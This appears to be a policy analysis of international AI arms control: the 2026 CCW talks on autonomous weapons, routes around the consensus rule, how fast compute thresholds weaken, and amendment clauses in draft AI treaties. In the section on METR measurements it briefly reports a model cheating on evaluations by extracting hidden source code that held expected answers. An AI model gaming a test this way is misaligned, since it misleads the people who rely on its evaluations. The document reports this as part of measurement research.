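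The agreed measures would have states use these weapons under a responsible human chain of command and set suitable limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of use. Where feasible, operators should be able to stop or disable the weapon. States should also guard against bias in data and AI models, and against operators trusting a machine's judgement too readily. The report says responsibility can't pass to a machine. But the group couldn't agree on which autonomous weapons to ban. The text included neither of the bans the Red Cross wants, on weapons that target people and on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict.

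### The conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, with the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni presiding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In a video message, he urged delegates from more than 120 states to move towards negotiating one with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

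Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed a mandate to negotiate a protocol within a year. They argued that the remaining disagreements should be dealt with in the negotiations, since another round of discussion would not settle them. Austria had made the same case in September. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch also called for a one-year mandate and accused some states of using the consensus rule to block progress.

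The United States preferred a non-binding document. In a working paper of 4 November, it argued that states could revise such a document more easily as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also claimed that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about speed is serious, given how long some ratifications have taken. But the American timetable was also slow, since it would have produced a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031.

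Russia had told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It said existing law fully applies, humans must keep control, and each state should decide how. It wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion and thought taking the subject to other forums would be counterproductive. China was less definite, supporting the continuous development of rules but only under a mandate acceptable to all.

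About 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that Russia repeatedly raised objections and proposed small amendments on the last day, and that Russian and American delegates gathered around Thöni as the deadline approached. The conference ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday. The table compares the mandate it adopted with the proposals, using details from 日本時事新聞.

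| Text | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states' proposal | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| United States' proposal | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

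The experts' mandate is to "elaborate" an instrument, and it does not use the word "negotiate". Their report must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group will first meet from 1 to 5 March 2027. Ten days of meetings will cost an estimated $348,700, so money can't be the main reason the group has so little time.

Disputes over procedure blocked much of the conference's other work. According to the United Nations, the preparatory committee's agenda had included confirming the 2016 rules of procedure. In November the parties did not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, and they could not agree on the opening part of their declaration. They also never formally reviewed how the convention and its existing protocols were working. The final document doesn't name the states that objected.

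They followed the consensus rule throughout, although they had adopted no rules that required it. In principle, the supporters might have argued that without agreed rules the Vienna Convention's two-thirds default should apply, but they would have risked a walkout and the loss of the mandate.

### An achievement or a missed opportunity

Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Thöni used the same words. The mandate goes further than the 2023 one, since the experts must now write the instrument itself. It also gives them two years instead of three and sets a date by which they must address the instrument's legal form. A diplomat quoted by Geo News also defended the result, saying the military powers had put up many obstacles but a protocol was still possible.

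The Red Cross regretted that an opportunity had been "missed" and again called for a binding instrument. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Max Tegmark, a machine-learning researcher who founded the Future of Life Institute, said that states had settled for a fourteenth year of talks while the weapons were enabling atrocities. Campaigners also objected that the conference had kept observers out of many discussions, according to Anews.

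Nakamitsu was comparing the mandate with a total collapse, while the critics were comparing it with what most states wanted, so the two judgements conflict less than they seem to. On the main question, though, the critics have the stronger case. The expert group must adopt its 2028 report by consensus, so any state that opposes a binding protocol can keep the group from recommending one. The mandate sets a deadline for a decision but gives opponents no new reason to change their position. They might accept a binding text if it is weak enough, which may be the most likely way to get a protocol on time.

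### Could an Article 8 conference vote?

States that don't want to wait until 2028 could use the majority route in Article 8. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) recommended this in August in case the review conference failed to agree on negotiations. It counted 66 CCW parties that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, one more than the 65 needed. Actual support could be lower or higher, because some of those governments might not agree to a conference that the United States and Russia opposed, and some that supported binding rules in November may not have been among the 66.

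Even if states convene a conference under Article 8, it may still need consensus to adopt a protocol. The treaty does not settle the point. It requires a protocol to be adopted "in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the CCW by consensus in 1980, so on a strict reading every later protocol needs consensus too. Opponents of voting could add that the parties have adopted all their protocols by consensus, and that this practice may count as evidence of what the treaty means.

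The phrase can also mean that an international conference adopts the protocol under its own rules. The 1980 drafts say that new protocols shall be "adopted and enter into force" in the same manner as the convention. For entry into force, that plainly means the same legal procedure, and it would be odd if it meant something stricter for adoption. States that choose consensus year after year haven't necessarily agreed that the treaty requires it. If the treaty doesn't require consensus, the Vienna Convention's two-thirds default would apply, though to some parties only as customary law.

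The NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention let a third of their parties call an amendment conference, yet still give some or all parties a veto. This weakens another argument that supporters of voting might make, that letting a majority call a conference makes no sense if one state can block the result.

The case for allowing a vote seems stronger, but the answer is far from certain. No court has ruled on the question, and no such conference has forced governments to take formal positions. Russia and the United States have the most reason to dispute a vote. Even Stop Killer Robots, which recommends this route, does not say how the conference would decide. Sponsors would need to secure the voting rule at the opening session, and that argument alone could take weeks.

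Adopting CCW protocols by vote would impose less on outvoted states than voting does in most treaties, because no state has to accept a protocol. If 100 states adopted one over Russia's objection, Russia would have no new obligation. A veto on new protocols therefore protects a government more from criticism than from legal duties. A protocol would still matter to a military power that rejected it, since allies that joined might refuse to operate alongside its autonomous weapons, and a widely accepted ban can in time help form customary law.

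A drafter can prevent the dispute with one sentence. The drone treaty's protocol clause could say that if the conference can't reach consensus within, say, ten days, it adopts a protocol by a two-thirds majority of those voting. The clause could also cap the number of parties needed to call the conference, as the 1980 draft did, so that calling one doesn't become harder as more states join.

### Taking the text to the General Assembly

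The Arms Trade Treaty shows how states can abandon a consensus rule without restarting negotiations. Its first negotiating conference ended in July 2012 without agreement after the United States asked for more time. The General Assembly called a final conference for March 2013, again under a consensus rule. On 28 March, the last day, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the text. Mexico suggested adopting it anyway, arguing that consensus need not mean unanimity, but Russia protested and the conference president did not declare it adopted.

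After three states blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which approved it on 2 April 2013 by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The objections had delayed adoption by five days. The treaty took effect in December 2014 but did not bind the three objectors. Supporters of the nuclear test ban had used the same route in 1996.

The Arms Trade Treaty's supporters gained a great deal by leaving consensus, but they did so only at the very end, after spending two conferences adjusting the text to win over reluctant governments. The Assembly adopted the text with those concessions intact. For example, the treaty's export rules cover ammunition, but its reporting requirements don't. The mine-ban negotiators left consensus earlier and got the total ban they wanted. Leaving early can avoid concessions to states that may never join, but it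 may also lose states that further bargaining could have persuaded.

Supporters of limits on autonomous weapons have reason to think they could win a vote in the Assembly. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained. But the resolution only urged the CCW's parties to negotiate an instrument. It did not start a separate process, and some of the 163 governments might not vote for one over American opposition.

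The Assembly can also call a negotiating conference that decides by vote, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states approved in July 2017. Such a conference could start from the experts' text of September 2026 and add the missing bans. Russia's objection that other forums would be counterproductive is political, not legal. The CCW's own preamble notes that the General Assembly may examine whether to broaden the convention's bans.

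A group of willing states could also negotiate a separate treaty, as states did on mines and cluster munitions. They would choose their own rules and participants, but they would need a government ready to pay for the meetings and lead the work for a year or two. The advantage of an Article 8 protocol over such a treaty is that it would belong to a convention that the United States, Russia, China and Israel have already joined, so a later government in any of them could accept it without joining a treaty that its predecessors had opposed.

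### What it costs when the major powers stay out

The simplest objection to all these routes is that a treaty without the main producers wouldn't restrain the weapons that matter most. 日本時事新聞 argues that if the United States, China, Russia and North Korea stay out, Japan would be accepting limits that don't apply to its neighbours. In 2024 the Japanese government called for effective rules rather than legally binding ones, and wanted every country with advanced technology to take part. This is a serious concern for a country in Japan's position. The five withdrawals from the mine-ban treaty show that countries may leave a treaty when a dangerous neighbour never joins.

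The record on cluster munitions is more mixed. The United States has never joined the 2008 treaty, yet Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making them in 2016. This suggests that a treaty can affect a weapon's market even in countries that reject it, though falling sales would have been a reason to stop anyway. But the US government kept a stockpile, and in 2023 it sent cluster munitions from it to Ukraine, where Russia had been using its own since the invasion.

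States that stay out at first sometimes join later. China abstained on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 and joined in 2020. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it, but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify. Support during negotiations was therefore a poor guide to which states would eventually be bound. This weakens the case for diluting a text to win a particular government's support, since that government may never ratify it.

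Keeping the major powers in the talks also has a drawback, because autonomous weapons are reaching the battlefield while the talks continue. The Los Angeles Times quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy". The blinding-laser protocol, which had 111 parties by May 2026, covered a weapon that armies did not yet depend on. If more armies build their plans around autonomous weapons by 2028, a ban that is difficult now will probably be harder then.

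As with opt-in amendments, the absence of major powers also matters less if a state gains from following the rule alone. An army gains from being able to switch off its own weapons and from limiting where and how long they operate, because a weapon that attacks the wrong target may kill the army's own soldiers. A smaller group of states could adopt these rules without much military risk. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people is riskier, because a state that gives them up may face an enemy that uses them. Many governments would accept that risk for moral reasons or because they have no hostile neighbour. But the states most likely to need such weapons in a war are the least likely to join, so a treaty among the others would mainly stop the weapons from spreading further.

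## Measuring revision procedures against the pace of AI

The complaint that technology moves faster than diplomacy is hard to test for most weapons. Compute thresholds are an exception, because researchers have estimated how quickly such limits weaken, and older treaties show how long states take to change a rule.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

A compute threshold limits the calculations (FLOP) used to train a model, as a stand-in for its capability. But developers keep finding better designs, training methods and data, so they need less computation each year for the same result. For example, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better on a common test of general knowledge than GPT-3, which came out five years earlier. The two models used about the same amount of training computation,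 so a compute limit would have treated them alike.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes two problems that follow. A permitted training run can eventually produce the kind of model the drafters wanted to prevent, so the parties have to lower the limit. Developers can also train such a model on ever smaller groups of chips, which inspectors may not be watching. Lowering the limit deals with the first problem but requires inspectors to cover more sites, including smaller ones. If a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train such a model, Barnett thinks controls based on computation would probably become infeasible.

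A training limit also does not cover the computation a model uses once it is running, so developers can improve results without more training by letting a finished model work on a problem for longer.

### How fast the gain is

Researchers express the gain as a yearly factor. A factor of 3 means a developer can reach the same capability a year later with a third of the computation.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the training computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability, *C*. For models trained with the same methods and data, they assumed that *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is the training computation, *k* is how much capability rises with extra computation, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. Among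 leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year and *k* averaged 0.168, so the yearly factor is *e* to the power 0.297/0.168.

The weak point is the estimate of *k*, which rests on only three families of four models each, all versions of Meta's LLaMA. One family implied a gain of about fourfold a year and another about twentyfold, and the full range ran from 1 (no gain) to 50. Tracking the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models raised the central estimate to 9.

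Other estimates vary just as widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 study of 231 language models, which found that the computation needed halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of nearly 3 a year. The current guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which settles on about 20 despite its title, with a range of 2 to 200. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only about 1.6 when the amount of data and model size are held fixed.

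Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Gundlach's figure leaves out much of the contribution of better data, which Epoch AI suspects accounts for most of the gain. High figures may partly reflect distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. This reduces the compute needed to match an existing model but doesn't by itself surpass it. If a worldwide limit worked, no one would train larger models to distill, so this part of the gain should eventually run out.

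### What a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP loses

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and the parties don't change the limit. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years a run at the limit achieves what would have taken *g*ᵗ times as much computation when the treaty took effect.

| Yearly gain | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.6 | 4 | 10 |
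| 3 | 3 | 27 | 243 |
| 6 | 6 | 216 | 7,776 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

These factors measure computation, and capability rises much more slowly. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, the gap between GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) is about 1.05 units. Growth of 6 times a year for five years multiplies computation by 7,776, which corresponds to about 1.5 units. The best permitted model would therefore improve by nearly one and a half times that gap, which is a large change under a rule whose text has stayed the same.

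To keep the limit as strict as it was on the first day, the parties would have to cut it after five years to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP at the lower middle rate of 3 times a year, or to about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP at the higher middle rate of 6 times a year. Both are below 10²² FLOP, the level under which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let anyone train a model without approval or monitoring. An unmonitored run of about 10²² FLOP could match the original 10²⁴ after about two years and seven months at the higher rate, or a little over four years at the lower.

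Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50 times a year compounds to between 32 and more than 300 million times over five years, so any single five-year figure is too uncertain to treat as a prediction. But even a 32-fold gain would leave a limit badly out of date by its first review conference.

### What each procedure costs

The next table applies the two middle rates to the time that real procedures have taken.

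| Procedure | Time | Loss at 3 times a year | Loss at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone adjustment of 1990 | About 8 months | 2 | 3 |
| No-objection change that nobody opposes | Up to 360 days | 3 | 6 |
| Novichok change, from the formal proposal | Just under 20 months | 6 | 19 |
| Opt-in amendment of the mines protocol, from adoption | 31 months | 17 | 102 |
| Wait between five-yearly reviews | 60 months | 243 | 7,776 |

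The mines amendment was one of the quick ones. The 2005 amendment on nuclear material took almost eleven years to enter into force, and this kind of extrapolation means very little over a period that long.

When one delay follows another, their effects multiply. If a limit becomes too loose just after a review conference, the parties might wait five years for the next one and another 31 months for ratifications. By then the limit would have weakened about 4,000-fold at the lower rate and 800,000-fold at the higher.

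Parties also have to allow for the progress AI will make before a new limit takes effect. If they propose a cut that would restore the limit's original strength on the day of the proposal, and the change takes as long as the Novichok one did, the new limit will already be 6 or 19 times too loose when it enters into force.

A drafter can also start from how much weakening the parties will tolerate and work out how long they have. If they can accept a tenfold loss, a change must take effect within about 15 months at a rate of 6 times a year, 25 months at 3, and almost five years at 1.6. An unopposed no-objection change is quick enough at all three rates. The Novichok change would have been too slow at the fastest rate, and an amendment as quick as the one on mines would be quick enough only at the slowest. The choice of procedure therefore depends heavily on the rate, which researchers can't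 yet estimate precisely.

### The same comparison with task length

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures capability more directly. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. METR's original chart showed the horizon of leading models doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

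At that pace, the horizon doubles three times during an unopposed no-objection change, about five times during the Novichok change and nearly eight times while states ratify an amendment like the one on mines. Over a five-year review interval, it doubles 15 times, growing by a factor of 32,768. If models could handle one-hour tasks at one review conference, models at the next could handle tasks that take a person about 16 working years.

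Nobody should expect exactly that, because the trend comes mostly from software tasks that a computer can mark, and models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, that models manage much shorter tasks in real work and that the gap with the forecasts is growing.

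The measurements are also becoming less reliable. In May 2026 METR said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The next month METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A five-year projection would extend far beyond the task lengths that METR has been able to measure well.

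The pace may also increase. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data, METR concluded that the company's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. If the pace of efficiency gains also doubled, a compute limit would lose as much in two and a half years as the first table shows it losing in five.

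The four-month doubling also includes the effect of larger training runs, which a compute limit would stop. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms would add about 0.3 units of capability a year at fixed computation, and they give a formula that converts capability into time horizon. By that formula, the horizon would roughly triple each year under a fixed limit and grow about 250-fold over five years, from one hour to about six working weeks. With their low estimate of 0.1 units a year, one hour would become less than a working day, and with their high estimate of 0.5, about five working years. These figures are probably a fairer guide to what a treaty would face than the four-month doubling, though they depend on applying one uncertain formula to the result of another.

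### Rules without a number

Rules defined by purpose or by human control have no numerical threshold that better algorithms could make obsolete. For example, a duty to keep weapons under a responsible human chain of command applies however little computation went into the software. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a numerical limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which the draft treaty describes as an imperfect proxy, and a ban on human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of the computation used.

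This works well for rules on using weapons, since investigators can ask who gave an order and what that person knew. It works less well for rules on training, because developers train general-purpose models before anyone has settled what to use them for. Someone would also have to decide whether a model counts as human-level, and METR's difficulties suggest this judgement won't get easier.

Inspectors would still need a number to decide which data centres to visit. As with the Novichoks in 2018, the ban would stay intact while the means of checking it went out of date. For AI, this would happen at the rates in the first table. The arithmetic is therefore little guide to how long a general ban would last, but it shows how often the parties would have to update the inspection rules.

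### Disagreement and delay

Political disagreement has often caused more delay than procedure, as in the CCW talks on autonomous weapons. If a compute limit becomes 6 times weaker each year, even the eight months that Russia's objection added to the listing of Novichok agents under the Chemical Weapons Convention would make it about three times weaker.

The unopposed procedure takes up to 360 days, so even if every government agreed at once, a compute limit could weaken by a factor of 3 to 6 before the change took effect. A faster procedure can reduce that loss, but it can't do much about governments that don't want the change.

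Procedure also affects how much an objecting state gains from stalling. It gets a few more months without inspections by delaying an update to a list of chemicals, but more capable models every month by delaying a cut in a compute limit. Some states would also gain more than others. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by a factor of up to 61 in the computation they need for the same capability. The state whose developers have the best methods gets the most out of each permitted run, so it may have the least reason to agree to a cut.

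Waiting may also make agreement harder. Barnett expects that economies will depend more on AI and that AI companies will gain political influence, which would make restrictions harder to support. He acknowledges that public opinion could move the other way if many people lose their jobs or criminals misuse AI. If he is right about the overall direction, a slow procedure adds to the disagreement that critics blame for the delay.

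### If the treaty slows research

The calculations so far assume that research continues as before. A treaty could restrict it, and Barnett thinks some restrictions would be necessary to hold AI back for more than a few months. The MIRI draft would have inspectors check that monitored training runs use only approved methods. If such rules cut the yearly gain to a factor of 1.2, a limit would weaken by a factor of only 2.5 in five years, and an ordinary review conference could keep up.

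A limit on computation might slow progress even without rules on research. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 by removing innovations from a small model and measuring the effect. Their experiments and other published results accounted for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales. Most of the rest seemed to come from changes that help more as training runs grow, chiefly the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If future advances are similar, developers who can't train larger models will miss much of the benefit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which capabilities eventually stop rising once training computation stops growing.

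This evidence is suggestive but thin. Gundlach and colleagues trained very small models and extrapolated to runs about a hundred thousand times larger. Epoch AI also points out that models recently improved for about a year without much growth in training computation, probably because of better data. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would still let developers use every method that is effective below that size.

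Research restrictions are also hard to enforce. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, which may be feasible while relatively few people can advance the field. But researchers can move to countries that don't cooperate, and governments may refuse to open classified programmes to inspectors. If AI systems can do the research themselves, restrictions aimed at people would achieve much less.

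So the parties can accept a slower revision procedure only if the research restrictions are effective, and they may not find out in time whether they are. Current estimates of the yearly gain depend on published test scores and on what developers disclose about their training runs. A state that broke the research rules would keep its results secret, so the official estimate could stay low while the actual gain rose.

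## Drafting revision clauses for an AI treaty

A compute limit can become mostly ineffective within a year or two, so the clause for changing it matters about as much as the limit itself. Five texts show how people have written such clauses for AI, and only one is a real treaty.

That treaty is the convention on AI and human rights that the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened for signature in Vilnius in 2024. It sets broad duties, such as assessing the risks of AI systems and giving people a remedy for violations of their rights, but no numerical limits. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024) left national defence and most research on unreleased systems out of its scope, so it is hardly an arms-control treaty. But governments negotiated its revision clause, which is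 not true of the other four.

Those four are researchers' proposals. An illustrative treaty accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks) would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI published that November, shares much of the book treaty's wording but puts the United States and China in charge. Miotti's 2023 compute-cap treaty is shorter and vaguer. All three ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. *United Nations Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Use* (Begishev, 2026) would instead ban weapons that select and hit targets without meaningful human control. The CCW's parties have yet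 to open negotiations on that subject.

### The amendment clauses compared

| Text | Who may propose an amendment | Who decides, and by what vote | Whom it binds, and when | Regular review | Reservations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European convention | Any party, the Committee of Ministers or the parties' conference | The Committee of Ministers; the clause sets no majority | Every party, 30 days after all have accepted | Periodic, no fixed interval | One, for federal states |
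| Book's treaty | Any party, but a third must support considering it | All parties, with none against | Every party, no date given | Every three years | Not mentioned in the revision clause |
| US-China agreement | The Executive Council; other parties may only recommend | The Executive Council, by consensus | Every party, as soon as the Council agrees | Every three years | No article on them |
| Compute-cap treaty | No clause | No clause | No clause | At least once a year | No clause |
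| Autonomous-weapons convention | Any party, but a third must support a conference | A conference; the clause sets no majority | Every party, 30 days after all have ratified | None, though the parties meet yearly | No clause |

The European convention is very hard to amend. The Committee of Ministers, made up of the Council of Europe's member governments, has to approve the text, and then every party has to accept it. Parties from outside the Council have no seat on the Committee, but each can block an amendment by not accepting it. This rigidity probably does little harm, because the convention's broad duties rarely need updating and the parties' conference can recommend how to interpret them. The same clause would badly weaken a treaty with numerical limits, which would need updating more often.

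The convention's one permitted reservation would also be dangerous in a compute treaty. It lets a federal state limit its obligations to fit the division of powers between its central government and its provinces, as long as the central government stays bound. If a compute treaty copied this, a data centre could escape the treaty's limit by being in a province that the central government could only encourage to comply. Another provision of the convention works somewhat like a reservation. Each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", and the draft let a party amend that declaration at any time.

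If a treaty has no reservations clause, states may still make reservations that are compatible with its object and purpose. A state could hardly join the book's treaty with a reservation setting its own limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. But it might join with a reservation refusing to obey emergency orders, and other parties could argue for years about whether the treaty's purpose allows that. One sentence banning reservations to the limits and to the procedures for changing them would prevent this dispute.

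### Silence and unanimity in the book's treaty

Paragraphs 4 and 5 of If Anyone Builds It's *Article XIV* seem to contradict each other. Paragraph 4 requires amendments to the main text to be "accepted by all State Parties (with no negative votes)". Paragraph 5 treats a proposal as approved if the treaty's Executive Council recommends it and no party rejects it within 90 days. A proposal can therefore be approved under paragraph 5 even if some states never respond, though those states have not accepted it in the ordinary sense.

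The paragraphs are consistent if silence counts as acceptance whenever the Council has recommended the change. An amendment could then pass in 90 days unless a party objected. But amendments to the treaty's purposes and voting rules could pass the same way, and a government could let one through without consulting its parliament.

They also fit if paragraph 5 covers only technical changes. The wording gives this reading some support, since paragraph 5 refers to "the changes" and not to amendments, and it resembles the no-objection procedure that the Chemical Weapons Convention reserves for technical matters. However, the book's treaty already has a faster route for most technical changes, so paragraph 5 would apply to very few. A lawyer could also argue that "approved" means only adopted, and that every state must still ratify afterwards. In that case, one slow parliament could delay the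 amendment for years.

Treating silence as acceptance seems the most natural reading, because it gives both paragraphs a purpose. But an amendment would take effect in three months under one reading and might never take effect under another, so a drafter should make the rule explicit. Paragraph 5 needs to specify which changes it covers, that silence counts as acceptance of them, and what happens after an objection. An objection leads to a vote in the chemical treaty, but Article XIV doesn't specify a next step.

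### A veto by doing nothing

Begishev's Article 16 closely resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention's amendment clause. Under both, a third of the parties can call a conference by notifying the Director-General within 30 days, and amendments take effect for everyone 30 days after the last required ratification. But the Convention also requires a majority of all parties to vote for an amendment and none to vote against it. Article 16 has no voting rule, so treaty law's default would presumably apply, and two thirds of the states voting could adopt the text.

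The more serious difference is in who must ratify an amendment. The chemical treaty requires ratification only from the states that voted for it. Article 16 requires it from "all Participating States referred to in Paragraph 1", which seems to mean every party, since paragraph 1 provides that any party may propose an amendment. A government that wants to block an amendment to the chemical treaty has to attend the conference and vote against it in public, whereas under Article 16 it can block one by not ratifying. If sixty parties each had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying within five years, independently of one another, an amendment would have about a 5 per cent chance of taking effect in that time.

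Article 16 also applies this procedure to the annexes, which list the technical signs of autonomy and the steps of an inspection. The convention has no equivalent of the chemical treaty's quicker route for technical changes. Begishev writes that the convention's success will depend partly on whether its verification can adapt to rapid technical change, but under Article 16 a single parliament could block any change to the inspection annex.

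The draft also lacks a clause on when it enters into force, although its deadlines for declaring and destroying weapons run from that date. By default, every state that negotiated the convention would have to ratify it before it bound any of them.

### A yearly review with no power to decide

Of the five drafts, Miotti's has the most frequent reviews. Under Article III, the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the main threshold, and they recognise that both thresholds are imperfect and "will be updated over time". Under Article X, a yearly conference discusses possible changes to both thresholds. Neither article gives its meeting the power to change anything or sets a voting rule.

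Article VI gives the power to adjust the thresholds to an international agency. The agency does not exist, and the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create one. The treaty takes effect 60 days after the second ratification, so its limit could bind states for years before anyone had authority to lower it. The parties could still amend the treaty under the default rules, but a lower limit would bind only the states that ratified the amendment. A short interim clause would help by letting two thirds of the yearly conference lower the thresholds until the agency opens.

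Lowering the limit would create another problem, because the draft bans possessing and using AI systems above it as well as developing them. If the limit fell from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, every existing model in between would apparently become illegal immediately, including ones that hospitals or banks had bought lawfully. A drafter should state whether a cut applies to existing models. Exempting them is simpler, but it rewards developers who rush to finish a training run before the cut.

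### Fifteen seats or two

The book's treaty and the US-China agreement both let a small body change technical limits without an amendment, but they give control of that body to very different states.

Article III of *If Anyone Builds It* gives the Executive Council fifteen seats. Five belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the parties elect the other ten for two-year terms. No member has a veto. The agency's technical staff propose changes, and if the Council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members voting decides. The quorum is ten, so six governments could change the limit worldwide, even if the United States and China might both vote against it.

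MIRI's later draft removes that possibility. Its Council begins with only those two countries, and MIRI's *Summary* says it may "perhaps ultimately" consist of them alone. Either can veto the technical body's decisions, and together they can amend any article, including the statement of purpose. Other parties may send recommendations, which the Council need not adopt. The commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says amendments need "substantial support from the parties", but the treaty text requires only two states to agree, however many have joined.

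The reasons for this are that the two countries lead the field, no agreement would work without them, and a rule that needs fewer signatures can change faster. The Council can also admit new members, but each would get a veto, so wider representation would make the limits harder to change.

### One new training method

Suppose a laboratory publishes a method that cuts the computation needed for a given capability to a tenth. A run of 10²³ FLOP can now produce what used to take 10²⁴, so the old limit no longer prevents what its drafters intended. To restore its effect, the parties would have to divide the thresholds by ten.

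| Text | Who could act first | How soon | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European convention | Each government, on its own territory | As fast as its own law allows | No other party, but the rule restrains only that country |
| Book's treaty | The Director-General | At once, for 30 days | Half the Council members voting, or six who stay away |
| US-China agreement | Nobody needs to act above 10²² FLOP; below that, the Director-General | At once, for 30 days | The United States or China |
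| Compute-cap treaty | The yearly conference, which can only discuss a cut | Up to a year | The text gives no answer |
| Autonomous-weapons convention | Nobody needs to act on the ban itself; a third of the parties can call a conference on the annexes | No deadline | Any party, by not ratifying |

In the book's treaty, the Director-General may lower the limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The cut lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. If six members were absent, the Council would be one short of its quorum, and the cut would expire even if the other nine all supported it.

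The agency's power to pause training runs could matter more than its power to make emergency cuts to the limit. In Article IV, *If Anyone Builds It* requires advance reports of training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, the agency can pause a whole class of runs until it considers them safe. It could therefore halt every reported run that used the new method without changing the limit. A pause needs no vote and does not expire after thirty days, so the restrictions on emergency cuts may do little to constrain the agency.

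The US-China agreement deals with new methods best because, above 10²² FLOP, developers may use only techniques on an approved list. A new method is illegal until the technical body adds it, so delays in updating the list don't weaken the rule. But harmless methods, and methods that would make models safer, also have to wait, and either government could keep a method off the list for commercial reasons.

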